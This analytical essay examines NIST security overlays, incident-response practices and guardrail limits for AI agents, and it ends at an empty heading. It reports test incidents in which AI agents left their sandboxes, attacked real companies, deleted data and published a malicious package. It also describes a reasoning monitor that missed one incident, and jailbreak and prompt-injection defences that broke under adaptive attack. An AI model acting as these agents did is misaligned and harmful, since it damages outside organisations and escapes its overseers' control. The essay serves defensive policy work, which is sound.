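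All of these companies sell AI products or services and can use a certificate to reassure customers. Their entries are good evidence that vendors find the scheme worthwhile, but weak evidence that shops or government offices use the matrix to configure their own agents.

The clearest sign that CIS's guidance is being used is Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance*, which compares its agent governance toolkit with the general Controls. Microsoft considered 42 safeguards relevant, just over a quarter of the total. It rated its toolkit as fully addressing 28 and partly addressing 10, with gaps in the other four. For example, it counts the equipment inventory safeguard as fully addressed because the toolkit searches running programs, configuration files and code repositories for unregistered agents.

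Microsoft rated its own product and tells organisations to have qualified auditors make their own assessments. CIS has since made this easier with its *CIS Controls v8.1.2 AI Security Guidance Workbook* (2026), a spreadsheet for tracking safeguards and their owners across models, agents and MCP connections. Neither the mapping nor the registry entries measure whether an agent takes fewer harmful actions with these controls than without them. The shop could learn more by giving a test copy of its agent the Friday instruction and counting the refunds.

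## The 2026 incidents in which agents entered outside systems

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. These incidents affected outsiders, whereas an online shop bears most of the loss itself when its agent issues the wrong refunds. No outside attacker had hijacked the agents, so overlays that start from a list of attacks do not fit these incidents well.

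### Anthropic's four incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, described three break-ins. Anthropic added a fourth on 9 September. All four took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information.

Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full abilities.

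| Model | What led it outside | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared a name with a real company | Attacked the real company in four runs, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
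| Internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and within two days found three incidents. The search missed a fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

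Other developers had similar cases. Meta learned of its incident from a testing partner, according to Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for the test.

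### What ordinary controls would have stopped

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. The six controls in the table address that isolation and the failure to notice it was missing. All six are in the low baseline, so they are part of the minimum NIST expects of any federal system.

| Control | What it requires | What happened in Anthropic's tests |
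|---|---|---|
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's outer boundary | The test machines could reach the internet |
| CA-3, information exchange | Approve connections between systems and document each side's responsibilities | The two companies misunderstood each other about internet access |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Keep a current record of the approved configuration | The environment differed from the intended design |
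| CM-6, configuration settings | Use the most restrictive settings that allow the work, and identify deviations | Neither company found the open connection before the tests |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Detect attacks and unauthorised connections | Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| IR-4, incident handling | Prepare for, detect, analyse, contain and recover from incidents | One incident went undetected for at least six months |

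SC-7 alone would have been enough, because its enhancement SC-7(5), part of the moderate baseline, blocks all traffic that the organisation has not specifically allowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April and set the company's own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But the drive did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An organisation can have a control in place but not apply it to its riskiest system, and NIST's 2025 method was meant to find this gap.

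How an assessor checks CM-6 matters as much as the control itself. An assessor who read the design or interviewed the engineers would have concluded that the environment was sealed, but trying to open a public web page from a test machine would have shown in seconds that it was not. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and an overlay could require the same check.

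How well monitoring under SI-4 works depends on what the monitor reads. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic was testing its own monitors on known cases, so they may perform worse on new incidents. In a sealed environment, any connection to the outside is a reason to stop, whatever the model has written. An overlay should therefore require a network traffic alarm that works independently of the model's reasoning.

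The boundary would have helped less in two of the other cases. OpenAI's environment was sealed, but its models found a flaw in it. A second layer of isolation might have contained them, but SC-7 does not guarantee one. The UK test included internet access by design, so the boundary would have had to separate permitted destinations from forbidden ones. That is difficult if the agent legitimately needs a large public website where it can also do harm.

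### What they would not have changed

A closed boundary would have contained the models without making them any less willing to attack real systems. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models seemed to believe that the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and now attributes the conduct partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

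The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed.

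Instructions helped for a short time. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An agent that works for 30 hours will have taken hundreds of actions since it read its instructions, so a scope statement at the top of the prompt is weak protection by itself.

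Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But every harmful action by the newer models followed a statement that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on the real internet. Much of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own products. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

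An overlay could remove two conditions that preceded the break-ins, although no SP 800-53 control can require good judgement from a model. Two of the four models entered outside systems after they had trouble reaching their assigned targets. Anthropic now tells partners to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look for another route when a target is offline. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort and couldn't, so every agent should also have a working way to stop and call for help. The nearest control, IR-6, requires personnel to report suspected incidents, and an overlay could extend it to agents.

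### Overlays that start from attacks

NIST derives its AI overlays from a taxonomy of attacks, but in these incidents the model was the source of the harm, and the victims were outside the system that the controls protect. An overlay writer who worked through the taxonomy entry by entry would not come across this kind of incident.

The writer might still select the right control for another purpose. NIST's January outline includes SC-7(10) to stop information leaking out of a predictive model, and applies it only to deployment and maintenance. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests before release, which don't clearly fall under any of the outline's three stages.

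A better starting point would be a list of outcomes to prevent, whatever their cause. NSA (2026) gives three examples: agents bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems, or exploiting vulnerabilities to gain access. For each outcome, the writer could ask which control would still work if the agent were hijacked, mistaken or reckless. Blocking outbound traffic works in all three cases, while a prompt injection filter works, at best, only when the agent has been hijacked. The taxonomy would still be necessary for problems such as data poisoning, where the defence depends on knowing how the attack works.

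### The joint key practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments used for model tests. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also suit those that deploy such agents.

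NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls or policies, including implicit policies. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is following an adversary's instructions, so the agencies do not treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

Anthropic's cases probably meet this definition, but this is open to dispute. Anthropic told the models to break into a target and set no limits in the prompts on where to look, so a developer could claim that the attacks were instructed. The better reading is that Anthropic directed an attack on a fictional company and implicitly ruled out attacks on real ones. Stating the scope explicitly in every prompt would settle most such disputes, even if it does little to restrain the model.

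The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. Anthropic found several faults in its internal test environments that models had used without compromising anything outside. At least some of these look like near-misses, and recording them would show where containment is weak before anyone is harmed.

The ten practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary set of security outcomes grouped into six functions. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the practices by stage. The last column of the table compares the stages with the CSF's functions.

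| Stage | Practices | CSF functions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Respond |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work | Recover |
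| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Part of Respond and Recover |

Each practice contains more specific steps, many with a CSF code. Step 1.5, for example, calls for a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. Its code is PR.IR-01, which covers protecting networks from unauthorised access and use. NIST maps CSF outcomes to SP 800-53 controls, so an organisation can trace that code to SC-7 and then use the assessment procedure in SP 800-53A. Without such procedures, the practices would be hard to assess, because a phrase like "where possible" gives an assessor little to check.

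Step 1.3, on giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task, has no CSF code. It has no close equivalent in conventional security, because software such as a database doesn't need instructions about which companies' systems are off limits. Step 1.8, on designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, would have been the most useful one for Anthropic and Irregular. Both companies had relied on a single setting being right.

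### The workshop report, IR 8621

NIST had begun work on AI incidents before these cases became public. Its May workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the workshop, proposed one workstream to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

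This division puts accidents in a separate category, which the attack taxonomy does not. But an agent that breaks into a company belongs in both workstreams, because the cause is a malfunction and the victim suffers an ordinary cyberattack. The two sets of advice will have to be consistent about who does what.

IR 8621 reports participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparedness and the roles of the organisations involved. It is useful evidence of what practitioners find missing but does not test any remedy. NIST says future work includes updating SP 800-61, its incident response guidelines, and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. NIST last revised SP 800-61 to fit incident response into all six CSF functions.

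Participants also pointed to monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. All three were weak in Anthropic's case, where the developer held the transcripts, a partner had built the environment, and the victims did not know anything had happened. NIST also plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. It should add the organisations that agents harm and testing companies such as Irregular.

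### Whether the practices neglect victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the key practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services, and so has a commercial interest in organisations feeling unprepared, but the criticism still deserves an answer on its merits.

Several of the practices could help victims. Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and step 2.3 calls for channels through which third parties can report an incident. Practice 9 could bring in agencies that can help, and practice 10 could warn organisations that have not yet noticed an intrusion. Anthropic's disclosure in July shows the value of publicity, because OpenAI's earlier disclosure had prompted Anthropic to start its own search.

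But all ten practices apply to the organisation that runs the agent, and they are voluntary. A victim can use the reporting channel only if it has noticed the intrusion and knows whose agent was responsible. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. No one had brought a lawsuit or an enforcement action over the incidents that Simonnet reviewed. Parnes is therefore right that victims depend heavily on the developer's diligence and goodwill.

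An overlay could make part of this assessable. Enhancement IR-4(8), which *IR-4 Incident Handling* reproduces from the catalogue, requires an organisation to coordinate and share incident information with external organisations. The organisation specifies which external organisations and what information. None of the baselines includes the enhancement, but an overlay for agents could add it and define the external organisations as "every organisation whose systems the agent entered". The information to be shared could include the times of access, the data copied and any credentials the agent used.

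The overlay could also set a notification deadline of 72 hours from discovery. Anthropic roughly met that standard, identifying the first three incidents on Friday 24 July and sending its notifications the following Monday. The victims of the January incident would still have waited at least six months, because the 72 hours would not have started until August. A rule requiring someone to check the network logs after every test run would have helped them more than any deadline.

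## Whether a fixed set of controls can be enough

An overlay's writers choose controls before they know which attacks an organisation will face, and attackers can study those controls before they attack. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails protects an AI system against every adversarial prompt (one written to get around the system's rules). NIST concluded that organisations should stop treating AI security as "one and done" and continuously monitor and update their systems. This advice is sound, but experiments support it much better than the proof does.

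### The theorem and its proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in a journal in May 2026) adapts a result about the limits of mathematics to jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt so that a chatbot breaks its developer's rules. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. Vassilev used Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

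In the paper, a policy sorts all possible prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. Vassilev represents all guardrails, including rules, technical controls and monitoring, by a checker. This is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it will never accept, whatever proof it receives.

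The proof has five steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one produces a longer one.
2. Pick a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
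3. Write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement, and then stops.
4. This program is short, because only the number *n* itself takes more space as *n* grows. If *n* is one million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
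5. Suppose the search program did output a prompt. The checker would have accepted a proof that every program for that prompt is longer than a million bits, yet a 10,020-bit program has just produced it. The checker accepts only true statements, so this cannot happen. The search never ends, and the checker never accepts the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

### What the theorem leaves open

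The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden or whether a filter would catch it. Step 3 assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts in order of length. Such a program could also check whether any given prompt is on that list, which is all a perfect filter has to do.

All five steps apply to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", but a very simple filter enforces that policy perfectly. The policy would be a bad one, because it blocks history students and misses paraphrases, but it shows that NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get past the guardrails does not follow from the theorem.

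Vassilev has a better argument outside the proof, and it gives good reason to expect guardrails to fail sometimes. Organisations usually want to forbid meanings rather than words, and language is ambiguous. For example, a historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break banks' encryption.

The theorem also doesn't give a reason to prefer updating guardrails over keeping a fixed set, because the guardrails are still finite after each update and the theorem applies to them again. NIST's case for updating is economic, with the aim of making a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can afford.

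In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) studied a guard that reads a model's output before anyone uses it, assuming that the model can produce any finite text. They proved that such a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy against programs that would ever delete a database, because a program that has run harmlessly for a year may still delete one later. A guard enforcing this policy by reading programs before they run must therefore let some harmful ones through or block some harmless ones.

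A control on the action itself avoids this limit. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees every action and can stop it. For example, a repository can refuse the coding assistant's changes to the main branch under AC-3 without any analysis of the assistant's code. Such a ban is less useful for the office assistant, which has to send mail, because a monitor that judges each message has to interpret text again.

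*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic result about filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Unlike Vassilev's theorem, this one rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything. However, Ball and colleagues constructed the models for the proof and acknowledge that these models may behave in contrived ways.

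These theorems don't give a failure rate for any real system. Amer and colleagues point out that a guard that makes infinitely many mistakes in principle can still make hardly any in a year of use.

### Defences that pass fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against known attacks or generic automated ones. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and used much more computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the success rate against one rose from 2% to 96%. The team also held a competition in which over 500 participants, between them, succeeded in every scenario tested.

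These rates are for determined attackers, some of whom knew exactly how the defence worked, so they do not predict how often an ordinary company's assistant will fail. But the original tests had given almost no warning of the weakness. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that testers tried hard to break it and failed.

Models have since become much better at resisting known attacks. Attacks from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this had solved the problem. Its AI attackers learned from each failed attempt and tried to make an agent take a specific action unrelated to its user's task. The table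 shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

A tester who used only Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. The stronger attacker broke 13 of the 100 scenarios in the same number of attempts, and 34 with its full budget. Products may resist attacks better, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model. The actions the attacker tried to trigger were also mostly harmless, such as logging a health reading, and a model might be more suspicious of an obvious theft.

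Controls outside the model have held up better so far, although the evidence is thin. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code that checked replies before they reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

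Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that systems such as CaMeL have also been tested mostly against fixed attacks. They tested a similar defence, Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. But they tried only one handwritten adapted attack, on one small model, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

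### Testing a control that sometimes fails

Assessors usually judge a control as met or not met. This works for AC-3 on a repository, which either refuses a forbidden change or has a fault that someone should fix. A prompt injection filter that stops 99% of attacks fits neither answer. The assessor needs to know its failure rate and how high a rate the organisation will accept.

Suppose an assessor tries 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

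0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, no failures in 300 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the standard formula for independent attempts. With 100 attempts at 1% each, the chance of at least one success is

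1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

An attacker who sends 100 e-mails could thus still compromise an office assistant that passed the assessor's test. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%, the assistant's failure rate per e-mail would have to be about 0.05% or less. Showing this would take about 5,800 trials without a failure.

Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Repetition probably helped less than this because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by letting the success rate vary between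 prompts.

Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem because they undermine the 1% figure itself. The assessor's 300 attacks are a sample from some larger collection, and the 1% limit applies only to attacks chosen at random from that collection. An adaptive attacker instead sees what fails, tries something different, and reuses whatever works. If the 300 attacks were all variants of one idea, they may also provide little more evidence than a single trial.

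Kurakin and colleagues' results show how misleading the calculation can be. Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 15,000 attempts by Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 in each of 100 scenarios. If these were independent trials, the failure rate would be at most about 0.02%, and no more than about three scenarios in 100 should fail within 150 attempts, but 13 scenarios failed against the stronger attacker.

An overlay can still set a standard for such a control if it specifies the attacker. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a policy as an acceptable error rate for a given kind of use and a given attacker, and naming someone to review the mistakes. For the office assistant, an overlay could add this requirement to SI-10 (the numbers are illustrative):

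- The testers know how the defences work and may adapt their attacks after each failure.
- They use an attacking model at least as capable as the best one available to the public.
- With 150 attempts per scenario, they succeed in no more than five of 100 scenarios.
- The result expires after 90 days, or earlier if the model, tools or defences change.

An assessor could judge this requirement met or not met. "Met" would mean only that these testers had mostly failed, and the official who authorises the system should read it that way.

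### Continuous monitoring, repeated testing and layers

A supporter of overlays could reply that defences can change even if the list of controls is fixed, because the list can require organisations to keep looking for new attacks. CA-7, on continuous monitoring, is in all three baselines, and RA-5 requires repeated vulnerability scans. NIST's announcement recommends constant testing by red teams, who act as attackers, along with continuous updates and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly, and the catalogue has controls for all of these. Vassilev had already linked the limits of AI defences to conventional security in March 2025. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) quotes him as saying organisations need "traditional cybersecurity measures" for the model and its platform.

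This reply refutes the objection that overlays are static, but an organisation could follow an overlay and still test its defences poorly. CA-7 lets the organisation choose what to measure and how often, so it could rerun old attacks every month and get the same reassuring result. CA-8(2), on red-team exercises, is in none of the baselines, so an AI overlay would have to add it.

Repeated tests need new attacks because a result can become outdated even if the system stays the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted one attacker in 77% of scenarios and a more capable one in 34%. Overlays will become outdated too. NIST finalised its attack taxonomy in March 2025 and released the next draft 20 months later. An overlay should therefore require organisations to obtain current attacks instead of listing the attacks to try. Few small organisations could do this alone, so the overlay should let them rely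 on the provider's recent tests if those tests covered similar tools and permissions.

Monitoring also helps by reducing the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an alarm that stops the attacker after ten attempts instead of 100 cuts the overall chance from 63% to about 10%. But attackers can often practise on their own account or on a similar model, and attacks that work there often work on the organisation's system too, so the first attempt the organisation sees may succeed.

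Layers of filters can share blind spots, like the three policy agents in the expense example. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through several filters combined. A second layer is more valuable if it does not have to recognise the attack. For instance, a limit on payments still works after every filter has failed.

Suppose the online shop's refund agent receives a million messages a year, of which 1,000 are malicious. The table compares the yearly loss with and without a $200 limit on each refund, which the payment software enforces.

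| Share of malicious messages that succeed | Loss at $5,000 per success | Loss at $200 per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $100,000 |

The shop cannot know which row applies to it, because an adaptive attacker could move it from the first to the second. The limit cuts the loss by 96% in both rows, and an assessor can check it with a single $201 refund request. The shop would still need a cap on the total number of refunds.

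Limits of this kind work best when the harm is financial or reversible. If the office assistant sends a confidential budget to a stranger, fast recovery will do little good because nobody can get the budget back. For such data, the organisation should rely mainly on information flow rules under AC-4 that hold even when the model is fooled. If it cannot write strict enough rules, it should not give the assistant access to the data.

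## One risk under the AI Risk Management Framework and under an overlay

Whether to give an assistant access to data it might leak is a decision about where to use AI, which an organisation should make before it selects controls. NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for such decisions. The framework covers much more than security, and it states outcomes without specifying controls. A company worried about poisoned training data could start from the AI RMF, from an overlay, or from the Cyber AI Profile, a draft that falls between the two. Each would lead the company to collect different evidence, some of which would not help it detect the poisoning.

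### The AI RMF and its companions

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. In the accompanying roadmap, NIST calls it "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic" and says it is flexible enough for organisations of all sizes. The framework has four functions.

| Function | General aim | Example for a résumé-screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Build a culture of managing risk, with clear policies and responsibilities | Name the executive who answers for the model's decisions |
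| Map | Establish the context and identify the risks | Record where the training data came from and whom a wrong rejection would harm |
| Measure | Analyse and assess the risks | Test the model's accuracy, bias and resistance to attack |
| Manage | Prioritise the risks and act on them | Fix, restrict or withdraw the model |

Each function contains numbered outcomes, 72 in total according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial summary. MEASURE 2.7, for example, concerns security and resilience, and MEASURE 2.11 concerns fairness and bias. Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation decides whether to go ahead with a system.

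The companion Playbook suggests voluntary ways to achieve each outcome. NIST says organisations can use "as many – or as few" of these suggestions as suit their work, and it applies the same principle to its AI overlays.

In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, AI 600-1. It covers twelve risks and proposes actions against them. The risks include confabulation (false statements that a model presents as fact), harmful bias and weak information security. A résumé-screening model that only produces scores is predictive rather than generative, so its owner would rely mainly on the original framework.

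NIST is revising the AI RMF, according to its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (notice on the online edition, NIST, 2023). In April 2026, NIST also published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The framework has kept its name so far. NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) a day after the September executive order on terminology, and the page still uses the name AI Risk Management Framework.

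### The Cyber AI Profile

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds advice about AI to the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). It gives separate advice for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome, it also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 and lists further references, including SP 800-53 controls.

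The Profile is narrower than the AI RMF because it covers only cybersecurity, but it is less specific than an overlay. Megas and colleagues describe the overlays as implementation-focused guidelines that complement the Profile. They note that the AI RMF refers readers to the CSF and the Risk Management Framework for help with cybersecurity risks. A company that starts with the AI RMF and wants to know how to address poisoning may therefore end up reading the Profile.

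NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and held three working sessions on it in the spring of 2026. In mid-November, the renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer draft.

### Six hundred false labels

Suppose a company buys 50,000 old résumés to train a screening model. Each has a label showing whether the person did well after being hired. Someone at the data supplier has a stake in a training college and changes 600 labels, so that people with the college's certificate appear to have done well. (The example and its numbers are illustrative.)

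The model learns to give higher scores to applicants with the certificate. Only 1.2% of the labels are false and few applicants hold the certificate, so the model's overall accuracy barely changes. The company later updates the model with its own interview results. If interviewers trust the model's scores, they may pass weak candidates who have the certificate, and those results will strengthen the error.

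### Under the AI RMF

MEASURE 2.7 calls for the company to evaluate and document the model's security and resilience, based on the risks it identified under Map. If nobody thought of poisoning then, the company could complete the evaluation without looking for it. The Playbook suggests red-team exercises, among other measures, but the company can choose an easier one.

The framework lets the company decide who does the work, which could be the data scientists, the security team or the personnel department that wanted the model. GOVERN 2.1 calls for documented roles, so if the company has followed it, an assessor can at least find out whom to ask.

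The assessor could then ask for the evaluation report, but the framework sets no minimum for its contents. One assessor might accept a two-page memo stating that the security team had reviewed the model, while another might expect a trial in which staff plant false labels and see whether anyone notices. Both positions are defensible, so the two could easily reach different conclusions about the same company.

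The freedom to choose a method can also help, because the evaluator can test the trained model directly. The company could score 500 résumés with and without the certificate. If the certificate adds 30 points on a 100-point scale, someone should check the labels on the training résumés that list it. The evaluator doesn't need to suspect this certificate beforehand, because testing 2,000 certificates on 500 résumés takes only about a million scores, which a predictive model can usually produce quickly and with little compute.

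A large effect does not prove poisoning. A nursing qualification should raise a nursing applicant's score, so a person has to review the surprising results. The same method can serve MEASURE 2.11, for instance by changing the applicant's name instead of the certificate.

### Under the Cyber AI Profile

The Profile comes closest to this case in ID.AM-07, the CSF outcome on keeping inventories of data and their metadata. Megas and colleagues gave it the highest priority for securing AI systems. They call for organisations to maintain the provenance of AI datasets and record how they transform data during training. They warn that modified data could be a sign of poisoning and that external data bring extra uncertainty.

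Two other outcomes apply. Under ID.AM-08, Megas and colleagues stress data quality throughout the life of a system, so that bad data do not spread. Under ID.RA-04, on the likelihood and impact of threats, they list data poisoning and "error-amplifying feedback loops". Such a loop occurs when the company retrains its model on interviews that the model has influenced. These entries are more specific than MEASURE 2.7, because a company that works through them will at least come across the word "poisoning".

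The draft doesn't assign these outcomes to anyone. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May working session proposed mapping each outcome to AI developers, deployers, governance staff or end users. This would let an organisation show auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity". NIST preferred this option but acknowledged it could complicate the Profile and seem to impose rigid roles.

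The proposed roles also overlap. NIST gives end users as an example of deployers and then lists them as a separate role, so a recruiter who uses the model could belong to either. The data supplier does not clearly fit any of the four roles, even though the false labels came from it. NIST asked participants whether other parties share responsibility, and in this case the supplier does.

An assessor could ask to see the data inventory. Two assessors would probably agree on whether the company had one, but not on how detailed it should be. For example, an entry with the supplier's name and the delivery date shows where the data came from, but not who labelled each résumé or whether anyone changed the label later.

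According to the May essay, commenters wanted NIST to be stricter about this and have organisations capture, sign and monitor the origin, quality and history of training data as rigorously as they do for code. One way to do so is to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a system. NIST outlined a minimum version with 14 fields, including training data sources, known limitations and evaluation results. Some commenters objected that the standards and tools for such lists were still immature, and NIST worried that the work might distract from the Profile's purpose.

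The Profile could lead the company to SP 800-53, but its references do not yet match NIST's outline for predictive AI well. For ID.AM-07, Megas and colleagues refer to CM-12 (information location), CM-13 (data action mapping) and SI-12 (information management and retention). The outline includes none of these three base controls, although it does include one enhancement of SI-12. NIST may have left out CM-12 and SI-12 because they belong to the moderate baseline, but that would not explain the absence of CM-13, which is in none of the baselines. The outline also includes SR-4 (provenance), which the Profile does not list for ID.AM-07. NIST should align the two documents before it finishes either.

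### Under the overlay outline

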